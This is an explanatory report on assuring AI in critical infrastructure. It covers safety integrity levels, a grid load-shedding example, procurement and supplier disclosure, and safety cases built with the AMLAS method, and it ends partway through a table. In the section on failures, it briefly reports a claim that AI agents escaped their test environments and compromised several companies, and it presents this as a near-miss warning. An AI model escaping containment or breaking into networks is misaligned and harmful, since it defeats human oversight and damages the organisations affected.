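# Assuring AI in safety-critical infrastructure: why the skills and capacity to verify lag behind what models can do

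## What assurance means in critical infrastructure

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers have done this for decades with railway signals and the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants, and the field has its own standards, vocabulary and independent assessors. Artificial intelligence is now being used in the same plants and control rooms. Much of it is software that learned its behaviour from data, whereas existing assurance methods are mostly meant for software that someone wrote to a specification.

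Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services, such as power, water, transport and communications. Under the US legal definition, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to an act of 2001, a system is critical if its loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. US policy sorts these systems into sixteen sectors. *Critical infrastructure sectors*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists dams, nuclear reactors, food and financial services among them.

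Some of these sectors mostly move information, while those that move water, trains or electric current depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. NIST's *operational technology* includes industrial control systems and fire control systems among its examples. A relay that opens a circuit breaker in a substation is OT, but the electricity company's billing database is not. A wrong command to the breaker takes effect at once, whereas a wrong entry in the database can be corrected later.

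### Safety functions, verification and validation

The main international standard for equipment of this kind is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its central idea is the safety function, which is something a system must do to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazard arises. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which people lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis might show that once the cover rises by 5 mm, the safety function must cut power to the motor and stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then uses the severity of the possible injury and how often people lift the cover to determine the safety integrity, which is how likely the safety function must be to work when needed.

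Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for the system's real use. Suppose a machine's blade must stop within a set time once its cover is lifted 5 mm. To verify this, an engineer lifts the cover 5 mm and times how long the blade takes to stop. Validation would include checking whether a finger fits through a 4 mm gap, or whether cleaners wedge the cover open and reach in from the side. A machine can pass every verification test and still injure someone because a requirement was wrong.

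A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules, poses a problem before either check begins. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI. The training data stand in for the specification. An engineer can check a network against more data of the same sort, but that is a weaker check than testing it against a requirement.

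### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), by how rarely they may fail. A function needed only in rare emergencies is graded by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when needed. One that runs continuously or is needed often is graded by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The limits below come from *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of university lecture slides by Rausand. The everyday equivalents are calculated from those limits, using 8,760 hours to the year.

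| Level | On demand: pfd | In everyday terms | Continuous: dangerous failures per hour | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | fails once in 10 to 100 emergencies | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | once in about 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | once in 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | once in about 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | once in 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | once in about 1,140 to 11,400 years |
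| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | once in 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | once in about 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The pfd column applies when the emergency comes no more than once a year, and no more than twice as often as engineers test the function for hidden faults. Above either limit, the hourly column applies. The two scales roughly agree at the boundary of one emergency a year. A function that misses one in ten emergencies fails about once a decade at that frequency, while the highest hourly failure rate permitted is equivalent to one failure every eleven years.

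The standard requires a hazard and risk analysis to set the level for each function. For the blade guard in the IEC guide, the result is SIL 2. The draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), does not allow a target for a single system below a pfd of 10⁻⁵ or a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the committee regards those figures as the limit of what fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

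It is easy to read too much into these numbers when they are applied to software. Hardware fails at random, through ageing and stress, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts. Software does not wear out, but a mistake in the requirements, design or code will make it fail in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur. The IEC draft says the probability of these "systematic failures" "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead lets a developer claim a level's failure target after meeting every requirement for that level, from how the team writes the specification to how it tests the code. So "SIL 3 software" means that the developers met the SIL 3 requirements, not that anyone has measured a rate of one failure in several thousand emergencies.

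Once training ends, a neural network also fails systematically, making the same mistake every time it receives the same readings. But several of the steps required for a conventional program to achieve a SIL have no obvious counterpart for a network. For example, nobody can go through a table of trained weights and ask what each one is for, as a reviewer can with lines of code.

### Three kinds of AI

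An assessor would treat the following three things quite differently, though people call all of them AI.

A small learned component does one narrow job from a fixed set of inputs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with eight other security agencies, mentions industrial controllers that run lightweight, pre-trained models to detect local anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. The inputs are a few measurements with known physical ranges, so an assessor can at least specify what inputs the component might receive.

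A forecasting or optimising model takes in much more data and returns a prediction or a plan, such as the date by which a generator will need repair. A person or a conventional program usually acts on the result, which leaves time to catch an error. But a bad enough forecast can leave a power grid short of reserve capacity for hours before anyone notices.

A general-purpose model is a large model, such as a language model, trained for many tasks and adapted by others. It becomes an agent when it takes actions through software tools over many steps. General-purpose models can take any text as input, and developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. CISA and its partners place such models mainly in business networks, away from the equipment, and advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. That separation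 may not hold. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which announces NIST's planned guidance on AI for critical infrastructure, includes agents that respond autonomously to cyberattacks among the systems operators may use. An agent that can isolate part of a network during an attack can affect the plant connected to that network.

### The running example: load shedding

A transmission company runs a high-voltage grid, where supply and demand have to balance from second to second. When a large power station drops out, the grid's frequency falls, and if it falls too far, other generators disconnect to protect themselves and the whole grid can go dark. As a last resort, the company cuts some customers' supply to save the grid, which is called load shedding. Conventional relays do this by disconnecting a set block of customers at a set frequency, regardless of whether the emergency requires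 half that much or twice as much.

The company is considering a neural network that would read measurements from across the grid and choose which customers to cut off, and how many, in each disturbance, so that fewer people lose power. The idea is close to current products, since CISA and its partners report that suppliers' devices already include models that predict grid frequency. In the first of two planned stages, the network would only advise control-room staff, who would make the decisions. In the second, it would send commands straight to the breakers.

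IEC's guide suggests that the advice stage needs safety assurance even though a human decides, because its examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted distinguishes more levels of use. Automatic shedding falls at level A1, where AI is part of a safety-related system that can act on its output without a person. Advice falls at level A2 if the network is part of the safety system but cannot decide, or at level C if it is outside that system and has only an indirect effect. The existing methods apply whatever the technology only at level D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function at all. At every level above D, the developers must finish training the network before it enters service, so the company could not let it keep learning from live events.

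Experience from the advice stage will also carry over less well than the company might hope. When a line is slowly overheating, staff have minutes to weigh a recommendation and act. The company wants automatic command for sudden losses of generation, which may leave only seconds.

Load shedding is also an awkward safety function because triggering it needlessly can do harm. Rausand gives any safety system two duties, to act in an emergency and not to act when there is none. In many factories, a needless shutdown mainly costs money. Needless load shedding cuts off homes, and perhaps a clinic or a pumping station. Nor can the company make the grid safe by switching it off, because a grid is safe only while a person or an automated system keeps controlling it.

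Suppose the risk analysis requires SIL 2 and the emergency occurs once a year. The company is then claiming that the function will miss fewer than one emergency per century. It can never confirm that from its own operating record, so it needs other evidence.

### Who has to show what

The developer trains the network and should be able to show where the training data came from, which disturbances the data cover, how the network performed in tests and under what conditions it performs badly. The supplier sells the protection equipment that contains the network and is responsible for the whole product, including what changes with each software update. CISA and its partners urge operators to have suppliers disclose how they have embedded AI in a product and where the model runs, and to require a warning if the supplier learns that the AI can give improper advice. They also urge operators to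 keep control over switching off the AI features.

The operator has the hardest task, because it must show that the network is safe enough on this grid, with these staff and this fallback if the network fails. It may set this out as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. An independent assessor checks the operator's work and must prove that it is competent and independent of the project. The IEC draft introduces minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and assessment. IEC leaves certification to separate bodies, which may hold accreditation, an official confirmation that they are competent. The regulator decides whether the operator may go ahead, and should be able to explain to the public what evidence it relied on.

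The operator is responsible for the grid, but the developer is the one who knows the neural network. Sheh and Stanley want NIST's guidance to help operators communicate their requirements to developers in a usable form, including the need for deterministic behaviour and equipment that fails safely. As of April 2026, NIST was just starting that work and still asking for examples of where existing guidance falls short.

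### Three possible shortages

This report examines the claim that the skills and capacity to verify AI lag behind what the models can do, so that operators adopt it faster than anyone can show that it is safe enough. *Mind the Gap*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), makes a version of this claim about AI in general. It argues that capabilities have advanced rapidly, while the standards for auditors are still evolving and the assurance of systems based on language models is in its infancy. As stated, the claim combines three different shortages, which have different remedies.

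The first is a shortage of methods, meaning that no known technique yields the evidence, whoever applies it. The report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate methods were known for Class III when the report came out in 2024. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or Class III. The IEC draft allows Class I software, and Class II software under extra requirements, but has no such provision for Class III. If the load-shedding network were in Class III, the company would have no route to a SIL for it under the draft, however many assessors it hired. The definition of Class III does not establish that any given network belongs there, and a network can leave the class when somebody finds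 a method that works.

Even where methods exist, there may be too few people and institutions to apply them. Assessing the load-shedding network takes someone who understands both grid protection and machine learning, and CISA and its partners warn that OT staff may misread AI outputs or lack the expertise to deal with a malfunction. The new edition of IEC 61508 will probably increase the demand for qualified people and institutions. According to its catalogue entry, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), it adds more detailed requirements on competence and independence. Voting on the text closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Money and training can close this kind of gap over several years.

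It is not always obvious which shortage is causing a problem. CISA and its partners note that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and not operational technology (OT). That looks like an institutional failing, since nobody has yet written a standard for OT, but it may also be a failing of method if a standards committee would not know what to put in one.

Access to information is the third possible shortage. Even if the assessor is competent and the method is sound, the developer may decline to hand over the weights, the training data or the record of failed tests. Operators also have reasons, including commercial secrecy and security, to keep suppliers from training on their operating data. A developer may then have built the load-shedding network without seeing how this grid behaves under stress, while the company cannot see what the network learned instead. Fixing this requires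 a contract or a law, and a buyer with enough leverage to insist, rather than a research programme.

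## How infrastructure operators use and buy AI

*AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a December 2026 paper from the British technology trade association techUK, says that most operators of critical infrastructure buy their AI rather than build it. What an operator can find out about a system therefore depends a good deal on the seller. It also depends on the system's use, because an operator has more reason to press for evidence about software that can open a circuit breaker than about software that drafts emails.

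### What operators use AI for

NEETRAC (2026), an electricity research centre at Georgia Tech, interviewed staff at two unnamed American utilities. One, a cooperative with fewer than a million customers, has used machine learning since 2018 and now has a language model in a private cloud. Its main uses of AI include answering questions about plant documents, analysing safety data and making synthetic data for SCADA, the software operators use to monitor and control remote equipment. The other, an investor-owned company with fewer than four million customers, has used machine learning for forecasting and analytics for decades. It has added Microsoft's Copilot for office work and is piloting a specialist language model on its own computers.

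The second company's forecasts are a familiar use of AI in utilities. The cooperative's document assistant gives advice, and if it names the wrong valve when a technician asks how to isolate a pump, the technician may well close that valve. None of these uses sends commands to the grid.

AI that acts without waiting for a person is easier to find in cyber defence. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* describes a 2026 survey of 600 security professionals at infrastructure organisations. The market research firm Censuswide ran the survey for Bridewell, which sells security services for OT. About 36% of the organisations use AI to automate their response to incidents. That could mean anything from filling in a ticket to disconnecting a machine, and only the second could interrupt a service.

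There is less evidence of AI running physical plant. Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey* links to a story about an "AI plant controller project" that the Dubai utility DEWA and Siemens Energy have taken to a second stage, but the headline does not establish that a learned controller runs a power station.

Outside electricity, the evidence is mostly general statements. techUK lists optimising operations, forecasting demand and detecting anomalies among the uses of AI in British energy, water and transport. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, more than 60% of European information and communication companies used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all companies. But that category includes software developers and digital platforms as well as telecoms providers, so the figure is weak evidence of how AI is used to run telephone networks.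 In the United States, transport is among the sectors that lag in AI use, according to national census data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the surveys count

Surveys of the power sector report high AI use, and many of them come from firms with something to sell. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it to monitor equipment and predict maintenance. T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press account of another consultancy's survey, reports that every responding utility is "piloting or deploying" traditional AI and 38% are piloting or deploying agents. That wording covers both a trial on one laptop and a system that a control room relies on every day.

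S&P Global reports that 35% of energy and utility companies describe generative AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation, followed by 27% for agents and 23% for pattern recognition, which came last. This order is surprising because these companies have used machine learning to forecast demand for years. Respondents probably had office assistants in mind, which spread through an organisation faster than AI connected to equipment such as turbines.

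Some surveys measure intention more than use. Utility Dive reports that National Grid Partners, the investment arm of a utility group, asked 166 utility leaders to rank their innovation priorities. Industrial News reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, 96% called AI a strategic focus and named a skills gap as the main obstacle to deploying it.

The US Census Bureau has no product to promote, and its survey sample is far larger. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to that survey, which had a response rate of around 10%. About 18% of American firms used AI, and production and distribution were among the functions where they used it least. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with tasks. These figures cover the whole economy, so they give at most a hint about infrastructure.

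Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). For infrastructure, the old wording was closer to what a safety assessor wants to know, because under the new one a water company that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as one that uses a neural network to dose chlorine.

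None of these figures separates AI that can operate equipment from AI that cannot, or shows how many operators checked a system before relying on it. techUK asks the British government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it, which suggests that no such map exists. Making one will be slow because many operators lack a full list even of their ordinary equipment. Computer Weekly quotes Martin Riley, Bridewell's technology chief, as saying that control engineers can explain exactly how a safety system works but not how many devices share its network.

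### One purchase, from tender to update

Suppose the transmission company decides to buy its load-shedding network inside protection equipment from an established supplier. It first has to write a tender. In a workbook for electric utilities, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) has them map what they already do and where the gaps are before they match a gap to a type of AI. Following that order, the company would first consider whether better settings on its existing relays would be enough. If not, the tender should state how far the grid's frequency may fall, how quickly the equipment must act and what it must do when measurements go missing. If the tender specifies only "AI-enabled load shedding", each bidder is left to decide what counts as success.

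The company also has to find out which parts of each proposed system use machine learning. Some sellers describe ordinary software as AI because the label helps them sell it. Others may not mention a small model inside a familiar device, and a buyer who doesn't know about the model won't ask for evidence about it.

Suppose one bidder reports that in 1,000 simulated disturbances, its neural network kept the grid stable 990 times and cut off a third fewer customers than relays would have. The company needs to know what happened in the other ten. If all ten began with the same two lines failing together, and the company's grid has two such lines side by side on a hillside, where they could fail together, the high average success rate is not very reassuring. The company also needs to know whether the supplier trained the network on those same 1,000 cases.

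Suppliers may not want to share information about their AI systems. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews with 28 people in government, industry and academia and a workshop with 11 more from industry. It found that trade secrets often made suppliers reluctant to share information, and that worries about copyright kept some from being open about their training data. One government interviewee called the origin of data the biggest issue with third-party AI. The interviews date from 2023 and concern intelligence and defence, but buyers elsewhere have since made similar complaints. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline*, based on a March 2026 workshop with buyers and sellers from many sectors, describes most vendor disclosure as inadequate and says that buyers lack the leverage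 or knowledge to demand more.

Three kinds of document could help at this stage. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. A system card covers the whole product, including the safeguards and the screen that staff see. An AI bill of materials lists the base model, datasets and software libraries, each with its version. If someone later discovers a fault in one of those libraries, the company can look up whether its protection equipment contains that library.

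Powell and Oswald found two problems with model cards. The supplier writes them, and the usual format does not separate claims from the evidence for them. Existing system cards are longer and more loosely structured, and a reader can easily find their evidence convincing without noticing what is missing. Powell and Oswald's own template covers more, including results at different decision thresholds, performance on inputs unlike the training data, and the rate of incidents in live use. For the load-shedding network, unfamiliar inputs might include a kind of storm absent from the training data.

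According to techUK, buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff do not know how to interpret them. A bill of materials identifies a system's parts but does not show how they behave together, and Powell and Oswald cite research showing that statistical guarantees for separate components may fail once the components are combined.

The company can try to write into the contract whatever the supplier will not volunteer. One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees said that "contract is king". The clauses they suggest would give the company a right to audits and spot checks, including by an independent third party. If the supplier is worried about its secrets, the auditor can examine the network in escrow, where a trusted outsider holds the material and the buyer never gets a copy. Other clauses would require the supplier to keep records of the training data, report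 and repair faults, and limit how it uses data from the company's grid. The City of Amsterdam has published draft clauses on several of these points.

A contract clause helps only if the buyer has the power to insist on it. A national transmission company might get the terms it wants from a relay maker, but a small water company probably cannot get a cloud provider to change its standard terms. A warranty also does not make up for missing evidence, because it may pay for damage after a blackout but does not help the company judge beforehand whether the blackout will happen. Even the payment is uncertain, since techUK describes liability for AI as almost entirely unresolved.

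After signing the contract, the company runs an acceptance test, which is its last chance to refuse delivery. It should use recordings from its own grid that the supplier has never seen. Severe disturbances are rare, so most of the test must rely on simulation, and the company needs to know which simulator the supplier trained on. If both sides use the same one, an error in how it models old generators will affect the training, and the test won't reveal it. The supplier may also withhold information about earlier versions that failed or results from other customers. Powell and Oswald's interviewees wanted independent operational test results and thought that buyers should still make "old-fashioned" site visits. The company should also check that the supplier installs the tested version.

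Someone then has to approve the system for use. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, requires both a technical and a policy review of each model card in its approval system, Bailo. But Powell and Oswald warn that approvers may hesitate to take final responsibility when no one person can see the whole system. If the transmission company goes ahead with the advice stage, it needs to record each recommendation, what staff did and how the grid responded. It also needs to be told when the same product malfunctions on another company's grid, because only the supplier may know.

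The supplier will retrain the network after the company buys it. The supplier may claim "improved performance" in a release note when the new version does better on most disturbances but worse on the two hillside lines. The company needs to know what data the supplier added, which earlier tests it repeated and whether the company can go back to the old version. Powell and Oswald want suppliers and buyers to revise the system card at every update or retraining, and to keep time-stamped copies of the system so that investigators can examine the version that was running when something went wrong. Better paperwork alone cannot establish how much of the original testing an update invalidates, because that is partly a statistical question.

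Some AI reaches operators without a new purchase. techUK reports that suppliers regularly switch on AI in products a customer already has under contract, sometimes without the customer's knowledge and often with nothing in the contract to govern it. A company's careful tender for a load-shedding system would not cover a new forecasting feature in its maintenance software.

### Who answers for the system afterwards

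In its December paper, techUK responds to this problem by asking operators to settle who owns the risk of an AI system from purchase to retirement, and to replace one-off assessments with continuous assurance, meaning monitoring that keeps up as a system changes. Beyond the individual operator, it proposes institutions for accountability, such as insurance, liability rules and incident reporting, and for the profession, such as training and certification. techUK would leave oversight to each sector's existing regulator and does not think Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the right place to govern AI.

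One of its practical ideas is reusable evidence. If ten utilities buy the same product, the supplier could prepare one body of evidence for all of them, which would save money and give small buyers evidence they could never have obtained on their own. This makes sense for facts about how the supplier built the product, but evidence about performance is harder to reuse. The ten grids have different power stations and weather, and each brings its own distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Each operator would still have to show that the evidence applies to its own grid.

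Continuous assurance also needs information that the operator may not have. The British government's September 2025 plan for a consortium to build an assurance profession, carried on Wired-Gov, includes information access among the consortium's first-year tasks. The consortium had started work by June 2026, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes the information-access task as mapping what assurance providers need from their clients. In infrastructure, the client will often be the operator. A transmission company cannot give an assessor training records that its supplier never gave it, so a useful map would have to cover the supplier and probably whoever built the underlying model.

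techUK's proposals are sensible, but its members stand to gain from them. They sell AI, and some sell assurance, so it is unsurprising that techUK presents assurance as a way to speed up adoption. It developed the paper with the research institute RAND Europe, through a roundtable, a half-day conference and interviews with members. These are good ways to learn where buyers get stuck, but they cannot show whether continuous assurance prevents failures.

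### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that infrastructure operators are taking on risks from AI that they do not yet understand. They see the same pattern in the 1990s, when utilities began gradually connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher with AI.

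Their main argument is that adopting AI will be hard to reverse. As AI takes over people's work, fewer staff will remain who could step in during a failure or run the service without it. AI also depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, since data centres use electricity, water and telecoms links, so problems in either could spread to the other. Large investments are being made now, so they want operators and governments to add protections while the systems are still being installed, before changing course becomes too expensive.

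*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) argues that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they monitor the systems it touches. Its author, Robert Lee, runs Dragos, an industrial security company that sells this monitoring. Survey figures from the consultancy BRG, published in ColoradoBiz, offer limited further evidence. They show that 46% of clean energy companies had used AI for resource forecasting, while only 41% of all respondents had AI policies they considered comprehensive and adaptable. Because a policy alone does not provide assurance, the 41% figure probably makes the industry look better prepared than it is.

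The opposing view is that exposure is modest. *Market Insight*, from the market research firm Verdantix, finds that utilities are adopting AI quickly for forecasting, planning and knowledge of their equipment, but only to a limited extent for autonomous real-time control. It attributes this to security, regulation and operational risk, and describes a principle that AI must strengthen the operator's control, not replace it. This account fits the NEETRAC interviews and the advice from CISA and its partners to keep language models out of safety decisions. If safety rules keep learned components out of the control loop, a bad model wastes money and time but seldom causes an outage.

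That is probably right about control loops in the power sector today, but it leaves out too much to be a measure of exposure. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of reserves even if the forecasting system sends no commands. Advice can turn into control without any change to the software if the company cuts the night shift from four people to one and that person has no time to question a recommendation. Safety rules apply to a system only once somebody has recognised it as relevant to safety, which is hard for operators to do when suppliers switch on features unannounced. The internet precedent is also relevant, because attackers have reached control systems through office networks, which are not control systems themselves.

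Recorded failures cannot yet settle the argument. Pendleton and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical case in which an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, cutting off power or water. In POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy urges operators to treat recent break-ins by AI agents as near-misses. Agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped their test environments and compromised several companies. These break-ins are evidence of what agents can do to computer networks, which infrastructure depends on, but they are not cases of AI failing at a job that an infrastructure operator gave it.

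Such a case could also be hard to recognise. If a poor forecast leaves a grid short of power, the investigation may record a forecasting error or a control room mistake without mentioning the model that produced the forecast. techUK wants governments to have AI's involvement covered in the incident reports that operators already have to file. Until that happens, the count of AI failures may be low only because nobody is required to look for them.

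## How a safety case is built and where learned components break it

The transmission company has to decide whether its load-shedding network is safe enough before the network has any operating record. In many industries, the accepted way to do this is to build a safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, and the railways after disasters of their own. Regulators were moving away from detailed rules, which tend to lag behind new technology, and instead set goals and left each operator to show how it would meet them. That freedom suits AI, for which few detailed rules exist, but it makes assurance depend heavily on the operator's argument.

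### The conventional route

If the company were installing ordinary relays, its engineers would begin with a hazard analysis. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The hazards here are shedding too little load and shedding load needlessly. The engineers would enter each one in a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions that should address them.

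Where possible, the engineers eliminate hazards through design. For each hazard that remains, they write safety requirements to make it less likely or less severe, such as "when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz, disconnect block A within 0.2 seconds". They also use the risk assessment to set the safety function's integrity level, which determines how rigorous its development must be.

The developers then write a design and code, and record which requirement each part of the code serves. A reviewer uses this record to find requirements that no code implements, and code that serves no requirement and so may make the relay do something nobody asked for. Testers write at least one test for each requirement and measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test has run a branch, they find out why the branch is there.

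The independent assessor receives the hazard log, requirements, trace records and test results, and the argument that connects them. Some risk always remains, and the organisation responsible has to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British practice is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the organisation stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

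The company should build the safety case as it develops the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that crash-free testing is only part of the evidence.

### Where the chain breaks

The hazard analysis mostly still applies when a neural network replaces the relays, since a blackout does the same harm whatever caused it. The requirements are harder to carry over. A relay's requirement specifies the correct action for every frequency reading. For the network, the company can write "cut off the fewest customers that will save the grid", but that does not specify the correct action for any particular disturbance.

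In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) call the difference between what people intend and what they write down a "semantic gap". Letting training data fill that gap is convenient when examples are plentiful, but safety incidents are rare, so there is least data on the cases that matter most to an assessor.

With a learned component, engineers also lose the trace from requirement to code. If a conventional relay disconnects the wrong block, an engineer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. A neural network has no such line, and Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard to work out how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing. Engineers usually collect more data and retrain the network, which may change how it responds to disturbances it used to handle well.

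Coverage also loses most of its meaning for a neural network. Researchers have proposed counting how many neurons become active during testing. Hawkins and colleagues accept that this can help find unusual inputs but say that it is not strictly analogous to code coverage. In ordinary software, a programmer who wants storms handled differently writes a branch for them, and the coverage report shows whether a test reached it. A network has no such branch, so mild disturbances on calm days might activate every neuron without showing the company how the network behaves in a storm.

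Finally, faulty data can make a product faulty even when its software is correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists labelling the images settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. In another of their examples, 93.6% of the patients in the training data for a kidney failure model were male, although hospitals would also use it for women.

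### AMLAS, stage by stage

The AMLAS method, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, requires other kinds of evidence where the conventional chain breaks. Each of its six stages ends with a piece of the safety argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence. Teams often have to return to an earlier stage when a later one goes badly.

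In the scoping stage, the team works out which of the system's safety requirements fall on the learned component. It describes the grid, the rest of the protection system and the network's job within it. The team has less to prove about the network if staff can overrule it, or if ordinary relays will still act when the frequency falls to 48.5 Hz. If the team relies on staff, it has to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. The requirement at this stage does not mention machine learning. An example would be "The protection system shall keep the frequency above 48.5 Hz after any loss on an agreed list."

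The requirements stage turns this into something the team can measure in the network's output. For example, the network might have to disconnect at least as much demand as the grid needs and at most 10% more. An average error would be a poor requirement, because cutting 5% too little could black out the country, while cutting 5% too much inconveniences some households. Habli and colleagues give a similar two-sided requirement for a wildfire-detection satellite, which has to find 95% of the active fires it images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Under AMLAS, the team must always set robustness requirements as well, which cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as readings from a grid with one sensor not working.

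Experts can validate the requirements by reviewing them, or the team can simulate a grid with an imaginary controller that obeys them perfectly. If the simulated grid collapses, the requirements are wrong and better training will not help.

Next, the team states what data it needs and shows that it has them. The data must be relevant to this grid, complete enough, accurate and balanced. Completeness soon becomes impossible to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues describe a road sign detector with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Suppose the company's grid has 60 lines and power stations whose loss matters, and the team distinguishes four seasons, six periods of the day and five levels of wind power. That makes 7,200 combinations for single losses and 212,400 for pairs. Under AMLAS, the team may leave gaps as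 long as it identifies and justifies each one.

Accuracy is hard to measure for load shedding because nobody observes the right answer. After a real disturbance, the company knows what it disconnected and what happened, but it can only calculate whether disconnecting less would have been enough. Most labels will therefore come from a simulator and include its errors.

The team uses three data sets. Developers train the network on the first and check candidate networks on the second. A separate group collects the third, the verification data, to try to break the network, and hides it from the developers. If the developers saw those cases, they could produce a network that passes them without fixing the wider weakness that the cases expose.

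The learning stage produces the network and a log of the developers' decisions, including why they chose this type of model and which trade-offs they made. Habli and colleagues report a medical example in which a known hazard shaped training. A model that recommended drug doses for sepsis patients made a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers added a penalty for such changes, altered the model's inputs and retrained it, and the figure fell to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians' rate. This is good evidence that hazard analysis can improve a model, but it does not show that the new model is safe for patients.

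For verification, people independent of the developers test the network on the hidden data. Every safety requirement needs at least one check, which may be a test or, for some properties, a mathematical proof. The testers also keep a log to show that the hidden data stayed hidden. AMLAS does not specify how many tests are enough, which is a statistical question.

The deployment stage puts the network into the real protection system. The team measures whether the network still responds in time on the actual hardware, lists the errors it expects and shows that the system can tolerate them. It also has to keep checking that its assumptions hold. If the developers assumed that a certain power station would be running, someone must notice when it closes. In a shadow deployment, the network receives live measurements and records its outputs while the old relays remain in control. The company has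 to repeat this stage for every update.

AMLAS gives the company an orderly way to find out what it does not know. Most of the steps need time and competent staff more than new science. But its argument patterns repeatedly include claims that something is "sufficient", and the team must decide what that means. AMLAS also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the company must show elsewhere.

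The original guidance concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Developers whose network learns by trial and error in a simulator would need a variant such as the one in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). In that variant, the data and learning stages overlap, because the rewards that developers set influence which situations the network explores and so what data it learns from. The paper demonstrates the variant on an example delivery vehicle, and a trial with a physical robot is still planned.

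### A fragment of the argument

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form. A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument. If the company's main claim is that the protection system will keep the frequency above 48.5 Hz after any loss on the agreed list, part of the case might look like this.

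| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The network's requirements are the right ones | Expert review, and a simulation with an ideal controller | The agreed list omits the two hillside lines failing together |
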